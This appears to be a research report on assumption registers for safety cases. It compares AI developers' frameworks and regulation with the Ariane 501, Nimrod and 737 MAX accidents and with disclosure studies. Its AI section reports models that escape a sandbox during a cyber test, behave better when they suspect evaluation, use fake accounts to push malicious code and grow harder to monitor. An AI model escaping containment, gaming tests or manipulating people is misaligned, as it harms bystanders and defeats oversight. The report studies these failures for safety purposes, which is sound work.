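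### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk follows a model through research, use by staff and public release, with a review required before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI gives no single list of assumptions, but it continually tests one of the most important, that its sandboxes can contain its models, by having its strongest models try to escape. An incident in August gave it good reason to do so. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test.

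OpenAI has also been unusually candid about an assumption that it expects to weaken. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". Monitorability is how well people can identify what a model is doing, especially whether it will cause harm. So far OpenAI has relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. The researchers studied two abilities that could make this harder. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they led OpenAI to expect that more intelligent models will be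 harder to monitor this way.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The company may revise the case if it learns something relevant after release. The framework does not specify how a safety case should present its assumptions.

| Document | Assumptions in one place? | Ranked? | Tested? | Conditions for reopening the decision? |
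|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Four broad ones in a sentence, the rest beside the claims | Strength of reassurance for each route to harm, but no ranking of premises | Some, by asking whether deception could have distorted the evidence | Conditions for covering later models |
| Anthropic's report, February 2026 | Four numbered claims on sabotage | A separate assessment for each route | Yes, with a claim about whether the model could undermine the assessment | A new report every three to six months |
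| OpenAI's account, November 2026 | No, it is organised by stage | No, though OpenAI elsewhere calls monitorability a core pillar | Containment, continually | A review at each change of stage |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case, 2025 | No, in running text | No | One pass mark | A four-month limit, with no measurable trigger |

Most of these conditions depend on the date or on the arrival of a new model, so they would not require anyone to act if an assumption about a model already in use turned out false.

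### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

All of these developers test models before release and infer from the results how the models will behave afterwards. This assumes that models behave the same way in use as in tests. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so researchers have started to measure how often models suspect they are being tested.

UK AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour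 as low.

The figure of 96% does not show that the model behaves differently in tests. A model can consider a possibility and dismiss it. It might also be just as suspicious when it is working for real users, or be suspicious and behave the same anyway. A little algebra shows what else a reviewer needs to know. Let s be the proportion of cases in which the model suspects a test, and let b be its rate of bad behaviour. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between tests and use,

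b in use − b in tests = (s in tests − s in use) × (b when unsuspecting − b when suspecting)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 20% of real use, it will misbehave in 1.36% of tests and 8.2% of real use, about six times as often. If it is just as suspicious in real use as in tests, or if suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the two rates will be the same. The 96% is AISI's figure, and the other three inputs are invented.

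The 96% does show that the tests provide much less evidence than they seem to. If testers ran 1,000 cases and saw no bad behaviour, they could ordinarily be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. But the model would have voiced suspicion in all but 40 of those cases. Seeing no bad behaviour in 40 cases rules out only rates above about 7% at the same confidence level, and the model may have been suspicious in some of those 40 without saying so.

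There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task invited the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

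This was a quick experiment on a single environment designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the results tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work this out. Even so, the experiment bears directly on what AISI's figure leaves open. The same researcher found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across a benchmark of such environments, but outside the benchmark it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, its low rate of cheating on the benchmark would be a poor guide to how honest it is in ordinary work.

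Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure differs from AISI's, which counts how often the model considered at all that it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the same results, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

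A model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

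Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Either better training or a better ability to spot tests could explain such an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over which explained the better behaviour of the models that followed Mythos 5. Better training would also make a model safer in use, but a better ability to spot tests would improve only its test scores.

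Developers can try to separate the two by making tests more realistic, by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, or by watching what it does in real use. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often recognise tests. The company's other checks include monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But monitoring depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, which OpenAI expects to become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

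A safety case that uses monitoring as a backup for tests assumes that the model won't recognise the tests and that monitors can see its reasoning. More capable models are better at recognising tests and may also be better at hiding their reasoning, so a register should list the two assumptions as related entries.

For Mythos 5.2, the assumption that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use is now too doubtful to leave unsupported, but nobody has shown that it is false in general. A developer could make it measurable by regularly repeating a sample of tests with and without a line telling the model it is being tested. If the rate of bad behaviour differed by more than a stated margin, the good results would no longer count until somebody confirmed them another way.

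### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring such a condition. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

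Under this chapter, a developer must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

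Each of those conditions is the negation of an assumption. For example, a justification that would fail if users had better tools than the testers assumes that they will not. The requirement covers only conditions that are reasonably foreseeable and would make the justification fail, so it picks out roughly the assumptions that Dewar would call vulnerable and load-bearing. A developer that complied carefully would produce most of the content of a short register, though the code does not require a single list of assumptions, or an owner, status or ranking for each one. A developer could also leave out an assumption by arguing that nobody could reasonably foresee its failure.

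A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially weakened. The code's examples include the occurrence of a condition the developer listed and a development that materially undermines the tests' external validity, meaning how well their results predict the model's behaviour outside the tests. Strong evidence that a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would seem to qualify, even if the developer had not listed that possibility. For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

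The public sees much less. Developers have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial and security information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to include the conditions under which the justification would fail.

### The American laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and what would lead them to update the framework. When they release a new frontier model, they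 must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

None of these duties explicitly covers assumptions. A developer has to explain what would make it revise its general framework, but not what would invalidate its assessment of a particular model. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published a conclusion knowing that a critical premise was false could be breaking the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

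New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a framework. It also requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require a register of assumptions.

| Rule | What it requires on assumptions | What must prompt a fresh look | What the public sees |
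|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assumptions about use, and foreseeable conditions that would defeat the justification | Any sign that the justification is materially weaker, and usually six months for the most capable models | A high-level summary, if necessary for managing systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Nothing specific | The developer's own criteria for updating its framework, and a yearly review | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions |
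| RAISE Act | Nothing specific | Much as in California | The framework, with redactions |

### The developers' own frameworks

Developers meet these rules in different ways. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports contain more than the law requires but are not designed to satisfy it. OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU. It also covers some risks from models that circumvent oversight inside the company. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its assessments if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

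OpenAI's main safety policy is still its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework also lists claims that could help show that safeguards against misalignment are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, criticizes it for treating an unspecified subset of these claims as sufficient. If nobody has to say in advance which claims must hold, a reviewer cannot tell whether the failure of one should stop a release.

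## Accidents in which a critical assumption was recorded, obscured or missed

Requiring developers to state their assumptions is useful only if the statements change decisions. Three aerospace disasters can help test whether they do, because official investigators traced each one to assumptions that people had relied on and learned much about who had known of them.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the fault to the inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's position and movements. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one backup, with identical software that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

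One part of that software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a whole number with a fixed maximum. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number exceeded that maximum. The backup computer treated this as a fault and shut itself down, as its specification required, and the active one did the same a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

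The engineers analysed every operation that might cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that those variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was correct for the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check whether the reasoning still applied.

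Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on the decision, but outside experts who took part in the reviews had little chance of noticing it. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code and concluded that, given the amount of documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

No rule required anyone to state the assumption. The specification for the reference system omitted the operating limits that followed from its implementation. The board thought a statement of such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had also agreed to leave that trajectory out of the specification, so the supplier did not test against it. In 1992 the project decided to simulate the reference systems in its full-flight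 tests instead of using real ones. The board wrote that including the real system could have exposed the failure.

### Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. They did the work between 2001 and 2005, decades after the aircraft entered service, and it cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

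*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "lamentable". The people involved widely believed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for some thirty years. Someone who starts from that belief will treat a safety case as paperwork to confirm it, and will not expect to find a pipe that could start a fire.

The safety case also left hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Anyone who accepts an aircraft with an open hazard is assuming that the hazard is tolerable. BAE Systems knew how many of these hazards there were. The review's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes handover meetings in 2004 at which the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained and gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly.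 The project team and QinetiQ, who should have read the safety case critically, were falsely reassured.

The Ministry's procurement rules required a safety case but did not ensure that the people who accepted it knew what was in it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call". BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, statement of December 2009).

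### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) relied on that one sensor and adjusted the stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would act again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

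Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and had relied on the pilots to deal with it. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
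- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a design needs, so the system's dependence on one sensor was acceptable only if the pilots did as Boeing expected.

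An international team of regulators reviewed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), manufacturers often assume that pilots take one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds would allow

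0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

of movement, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, enough for 2.7 degrees at that rate.

The FAA knew about the assumption that pilots would react quickly because it came from the agency's own guidance. The three-second figure was intended for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and have to wait before responding to it. It dates back to at least 1968. JATR found no studies to support it, but did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and industry had said that the methods for validating assumptions about human responses needed improvement.

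Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore relied on the assumption that the pilots would have only one problem to diagnose.

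Other assumptions were harder for the regulator to see. Boeing recorded them in internal "coordination sheets", separately from the design requirements. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence MCAS. Boeing had analysed the safety of revision C of the software requirements, then added low-speed operation in revision D and certified the aircraft with revision E. It did not update the analysis because it considered high-speed operation the critical case.

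Guidance on managing assumptions already existed. Boeing had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. JATR cited the guideline as an example of best practice, which includes keeping assumptions visible, and found numerous instances in which Boeing's process fell short. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the agency's behalf.

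After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and described the signs to look for. This still relied on pilots to recognise the problem in time. Flight recorder data suggests that the Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Power to the stabiliser apparently came back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

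### What changed in American certification

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA details of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. They must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted.

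The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice issued in March 2026, explains that "materially alter" includes potentially negating "a certification assumption", such as one about design, human factors or training. A manufacturer that adds low-speed operation to a system like MCAS should tell the regulator if the change could undermine its assumptions about pilots. The notice is interim policy without the force of law, and the FAA was still working on the regulations to implement the disclosure duty.

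Another provision, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, requires a manufacturer to make realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond, base them on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the consensus among human factors experts. It takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues the relevant regulations. A presentation by the FAA (2021) lists a review of the literature on pilots' response times as a project that was just starting, more than fifty years after the guidance with the three-second figure.

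The FAA has also revised its general advice on safety assessments. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, it asks manufacturers to consider their assumptions about whether a crew can detect, diagnose and respond to a failure, and what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. It adds that manufacturers should not use crew action as a substitute for appropriate design. FlightGlobal reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about how crews behave.

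### Where a register would have helped

Some assumptions in these accidents were unnoticed, unrecorded or out of reviewers' sight, while reviewers saw others but did not check them. The table sorts the main assumptions.

| Failure | Premise | What a register could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | Ariane: it is harmless to leave the alignment software running in flight | Little directly, though a related entry might have raised the question |
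| Unnoticed | 737 MAX: pilots will not face other alarms at the same time | Little, unless somebody searched for ways the response could fail |
| Unrecorded | Nimrod: the aircraft is safe anyway | It could have turned a belief into a claim that somebody had to support |
| Recorded but not seen | Ariane: the horizontal value will stay within its limit | A great deal, if the entry gave the limit and went to someone with the trajectory |
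| Recorded but not seen | Nimrod: the open hazards are tolerable | Something, if the customer read the register itself |
| Recorded but not seen | 737 MAX: the assumptions in the coordination sheets | A great deal, if the regulator received them early |
| Seen but not checked | 737 MAX: pilots respond within about four seconds | Little, without a demand for evidence |

An accident's category depends on whose view one takes. Ariane's outside reviewers did not see the assumption about horizontal velocity, but the partners who agreed to it had seen it and not checked it. Classifying the Nimrod belief also takes judgement, since it seems to have been an attitude people shared rather than a statement anyone made in the safety case.

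The Ariane 5 reviewers did not realise what might happen if the alignment software continued to run after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this feature allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and the project had used it once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Nobody could have registered this danger without thinking of it first, but a reviewer of the entry about horizontal velocity might have asked why the computer needed the value at all. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off immediately after lift-off, which would remove the need for the assumption.

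For the 737 MAX, a register entry reading "Pilots will respond immediately" would have left out the premise that no other alarms would be sounding. A search for defeaters could have found that premise, because a faulty sensor is an obvious way for MCAS to go wrong, and tracing the fault's other effects leads to the alarms. Someone would have had to find the premise before entering it in the register.

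The Nimrod safety case did not record the team's belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. Writing it down would have made its weakness easier to see. If a fleet suffers a fatal fire once every twenty years on average, and the fires occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of none in thirty years is e^(−30/20), or about 22%. A long record without a fire is therefore poor evidence against a rare accident, even before allowing for ageing parts. But the drafter would have had to admit to the belief in order to record it. An outside reviewer who asked why the team expected to find nothing serious would have been more likely to bring it out.

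A register is best suited to failures in which an assumption was recorded but not seen, though the content of the entry matters. An entry reading "The horizontal value has a large margin of safety" would probably have satisfied any reader. An entry reading "The value will stay below this limit for the first 40 seconds, on an Ariane 4 trajectory" would have prompted an engineer on Ariane 5 to compare the two rockets. The engineer would also have needed the new trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

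In Boeing's case, a version field would have shown that the safety analysis covered revision C but the aircraft used revision E. Software could detect such a mismatch without any knowledge of aircraft. Boeing could still have argued that high-speed operation was the critical case, but it would have had to make that argument to the FAA, which could have disputed it.

The Nimrod safety case already labelled hazards by status, as a register would. The labels "Open" and "Unclassified" were accurate, but the customer was misled because it relied on what people told it at a meeting. Another list presented by the same people in the same way would have made no difference. The Ministry of Defence's current rules require contractors to keep every hazard's status visible. A customer could go further and refuse to sign until its own staff had opened the record and counted the open entries, which takes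 no technical knowledge and gives a result that is hard to explain away.

The assumption about pilots' response time was seen but not checked. A register entry for it would have cited FAA guidance as its basis, and an FAA reviewer would have considered that strong support, because the guidance was official, Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models, and no one in the profession was proposing a different figure. A register would have helped only if it had required the data behind the guidance, because there apparently was none. The new American provision on response times requires such data, and it would do more to test this kind of assumption than a better register would.

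Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would already have flown the previous 737. The assumption appeared in a paper that recorded Boeing's discussions with the FAA, so the regulator could read it. It was false for airlines such as Air Canada, which had never bought a 737 before, and for the first officer of the Ethiopian flight, who had not flown the previous model before the MAX. In this case, giving the assumption an owner and a warning sign would have been enough. Boeing knew who its customers were, and could have reopened the entry when an airline without older 737s first ordered the MAX.

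### Does hindsight make the premise look obvious?

Investigators work back from the wreckage to the cause, so by the time they write about an unprotected variable, they have discarded whatever did not matter. Ariane's reviewers did not have this advantage. The board acknowledged that reviews in a programme of that size deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and that software errors of this type are not easy to detect.

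Suppose a rocket's register has 2,000 entries, one of which is false and fatal, and a good reviewer has a 90% chance of finding that entry suspicious but also finds 5% of the others suspicious. Before the launch, a manager would see about 100 requests for investigation, at most one of which would matter. After an accident, an inquiry would report on the one false entry, making a reviewer who missed it look careless.

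People had some of this evidence before the accidents, so it does not depend on hindsight. Ariane's engineers had narrowed the problem to seven variables and left only three unprotected, so checking those three against the trajectory was a small task. BAE Systems had labelled the Nimrod's hazards as open. The 2002 study had criticised the methods for validating assumptions about pilots. EASA had recommended in its review of the MAX that Boeing submit its analysis of how combined failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document.

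Ariane 501 was lost because the value exceeded its limit, the function was still running, and the computers shut down when they should have continued to send their best estimates. The designers had specified a shutdown because they were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can cover, but a backup could not cover a fault in software that both units shared. A reviewer who had successfully challenged any one of these decisions might have saved the rocket, so the odds were better than the example of a single fatal entry implies.

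A fairer test would mix documents written before an accident with documents from similar projects that went well, and give them to reviewers who do not know the outcomes. The more often reviewers raised equally serious doubts about the successful projects, the more of the apparent obviousness would be due to hindsight.

### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries investigate failures, so a collection of them is weak evidence of how often a practice succeeds. Three accidents in which people handled assumptions badly do not show that bad handling usually leads to accidents, or that registers would prevent them. The letter introducing JATR's findings gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on its other models throughout that period.

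The assumption about response times was doubtful long before MCAS existed, but less depended on it in earlier 737s. With MCAS on the MAX, a slow response to a single faulty sensor could be fatal. JATR found that Boeing had carried over its assumptions about how crews respond to such a sensor fault without formally validating them for the new system. A register ranked only once, for an earlier 737, could correctly have placed this assumption near the bottom. The ranking has to be redone whenever the design changes, even if nothing new has been learned about the assumption itself.

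Successes are harder to document, because when somebody corrects an assumption in time, the design changes and no inquiry follows. Ariane 501 provides a modest example. Before the flight, engineers listed the operations that could fail, examined the assumption that each value would stay in range, and protected four of the seven variables. The board found evidence of this work in the Ariane 5 code. It did not report whether any of those four values would ever have exceeded its limit, so the protection may not have saved a launch. The example does show that engineers acted on more than half of a short, specific list, although the fatal omission came from the same exercise.

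## Whether a required register stops drafters burying critical premises

Ariane's engineers drew up their short list of variables for their own use. When a regulator or customer requires a register, its drafters may prefer that nobody study it, because one doubtful entry can delay or stop a product. Whether the requirement works depends on what the drafters write and what reviewers do with it.

### The argument for a duty to list

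The case for a mandatory register has four premises:

1. Drafters know which of their assumptions are critical.
2. If drafters have to list their assumptions, they will include the critical ones in a form that others can recognise.
3. Reviewers will read the list closely enough to notice them.
4. Reviewers who notice a doubtful assumption can do something about it.

If all four are true, drafters can no longer bury a critical premise they know about.

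Drafters often know which premises are critical, but the accidents included assumptions that nobody had noticed. Knowledge is also spread across an organisation, so the engineer who saw Model M's score still rising when time ran out may never meet the person compiling the register. Requiring each team leader, and not only the compiler, to report critical premises would capture more of what the organisation knows, but it would also make the register longer.

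Law and contract determine what reviewers can do, and a register can't change that. A nuclear regulator can withhold permission, whereas a nonprofit that reviews an AI developer's report by invitation can only publish its disagreement. A register is easiest to defeat on the other two premises, which concern what drafters write and how closely reviewers read it.

### Complying without revealing

Suppose Model M's drafter has to submit a register but would rather nobody examined A2, the assumption that users will have no better tools than the testers had. The drafter can comply in any of these ways:

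| Method | What the drafter submits | Why a reviewer may miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adding entries | A2 in plain words, as entry 57 of 80 | It sits between "The test computers' clocks were accurate" and "The testers could read English" |
| Vague wording | "Test conditions were representative" | It is hard to picture how this could be false |
| Splitting | Four entries, on public software, private software, further training and better prompts | Each one seems harmless |
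| Relabelling | "Available tools: the software the testers used", in a list of definitions | The register contains only assumptions |
| A low rating | A2, marked "low importance" | Reviewers start with the entries marked "high" |

Relabelling exploits the weakness that Graydon found in context elements, which can introduce a premise without seeming to assert anything. Splitting is harder to detect. Model M scored 20% on T, and its inability argument fails at 30%. Suppose each of the four entries would add three points to the score if false. The argument then survives three false entries, which bring the score to 29%, but fails if all four are false, which brings it to 32%. A rule that requires an entry for any assumption that is critical alone or together with one other would therefore still let the drafter leave out all four.

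None of these submissions contains a false statement, except perhaps the low rating, and a drafter could produce any of them innocently. Cautious engineers list everything, and busy ones copy wording from the last project. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a study of companies offering shares to the public, concludes that standard wording most probably substitutes for producing information. It lets a company obscure something sensitive or cut short its own investigation, if the company is willing to bear the cost. A reviewer who sees only the wording can't easily tell whether the drafter was hiding something or rushing.

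### What a reviewer has time to check

Suppose one entry in a register is critical and false, and the reviewer has time to investigate eight entries, chosen at random. The chance of investigating the critical one is 8/n for a register of n entries, so a drafter can lower it from 0.8 to 0.1 by adding seventy true entries to a list of ten.

If a drafter splits the critical assumption across four of the eighty entries, the reviewer has a 35% chance of investigating at least one of them, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of investigating all four. A reviewer who has seen only one or two has no reason to combine them with the others.

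Expert reviewers can skim the whole list before deciding which entries to check, rather than choosing at random. Suppose the critical entry has a 0.7 probability of looking suspicious on a quick read, each harmless entry has a 0.1 probability, and the reviewer starts with the suspicious ones. The chance of reaching the critical entry in a list of eighty then rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. If vague wording makes the critical entry look no more suspicious than its neighbours, the chance falls back to 0.1, however expert the reviewer is.

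All these probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how reviewers of safety cases read registers. Lawyers and accountants, however, have decades of experience with compulsory lists.

### Consumers who don't read

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, examined laws that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, such as loan terms, medical risks or the conditions of a contract. They found several hundred such statutes in three American states, then reviewed research on whether these laws work. In one study, roughly one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms of an online contract before agreeing to it. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. A software company offered $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and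 3,000 downloads later.

More effort from the discloser helped, but not enough. In another study, researchers posted patients information about how their doctors were paid, telephoned them, quizzed them and repeated whatever they had missed. The patients learned a great deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

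Others dispute that verdict. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure often seems to work. Bubb argues in *TMI?* that the best design for disclosure is still undecided.

Little of the evidence about consumers applies to a paid reviewer, whose job is to read the document and who can ask questions about it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain that experts can handle a lot of information in ways that novices cannot, by recognising familiar patterns and breaking a problem into parts. But their point about crowding out applies to reviewers too. Drug warnings contain so much that users become numb to them, and a reviewer's attention is also limited.

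### Companies that list too much

The list of risks in an American company's annual report is a closer comparison. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required companies to disclose the most significant factors that make their shares risky. Its staff review the lists, and judges read them when shareholders sue. If a company's forecast proves wrong, a meaningful warning can protect it from liability. Both the SEC and Congress have asked for short, specific lists rather than boilerplate.

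*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tested whether judges reward what the official guidance asks for. The study covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate. It measures the length of each list of warnings and its vagueness, meaning how rarely it named specific people, places, dates or amounts. It controls for the company's size, riskiness and industry, among other things. Moving from the first quartile to the third in length lowered the probability of a ruling against the company by 7.6 percent, and the same move in vagueness lowered it by 13.7 percent. One judge, ruling in favour of Motorola, noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages.

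Judges who found a list inadequate most often said that the company had left out a material risk. Similarly, in a random sample of 200 SEC letters about risk factors, the staff asked companies to add a risk in 57 and to remove a risk in only seven. The staff often asked for more specific wording, but they were slightly less likely to write to a company whose wording resembled that of others in its industry. Length made no clear difference to whether they wrote.

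These are correlations, and the longer lists may have been better in ways the study did not measure. Still, companies have a clear incentive to list too many risks, because people can blame them for leaving one out but hardly anyone will blame them for including seventy they didn't need. Safety engineers have much the same incentive, since they can be blamed after an accident for an assumption missing from the register.

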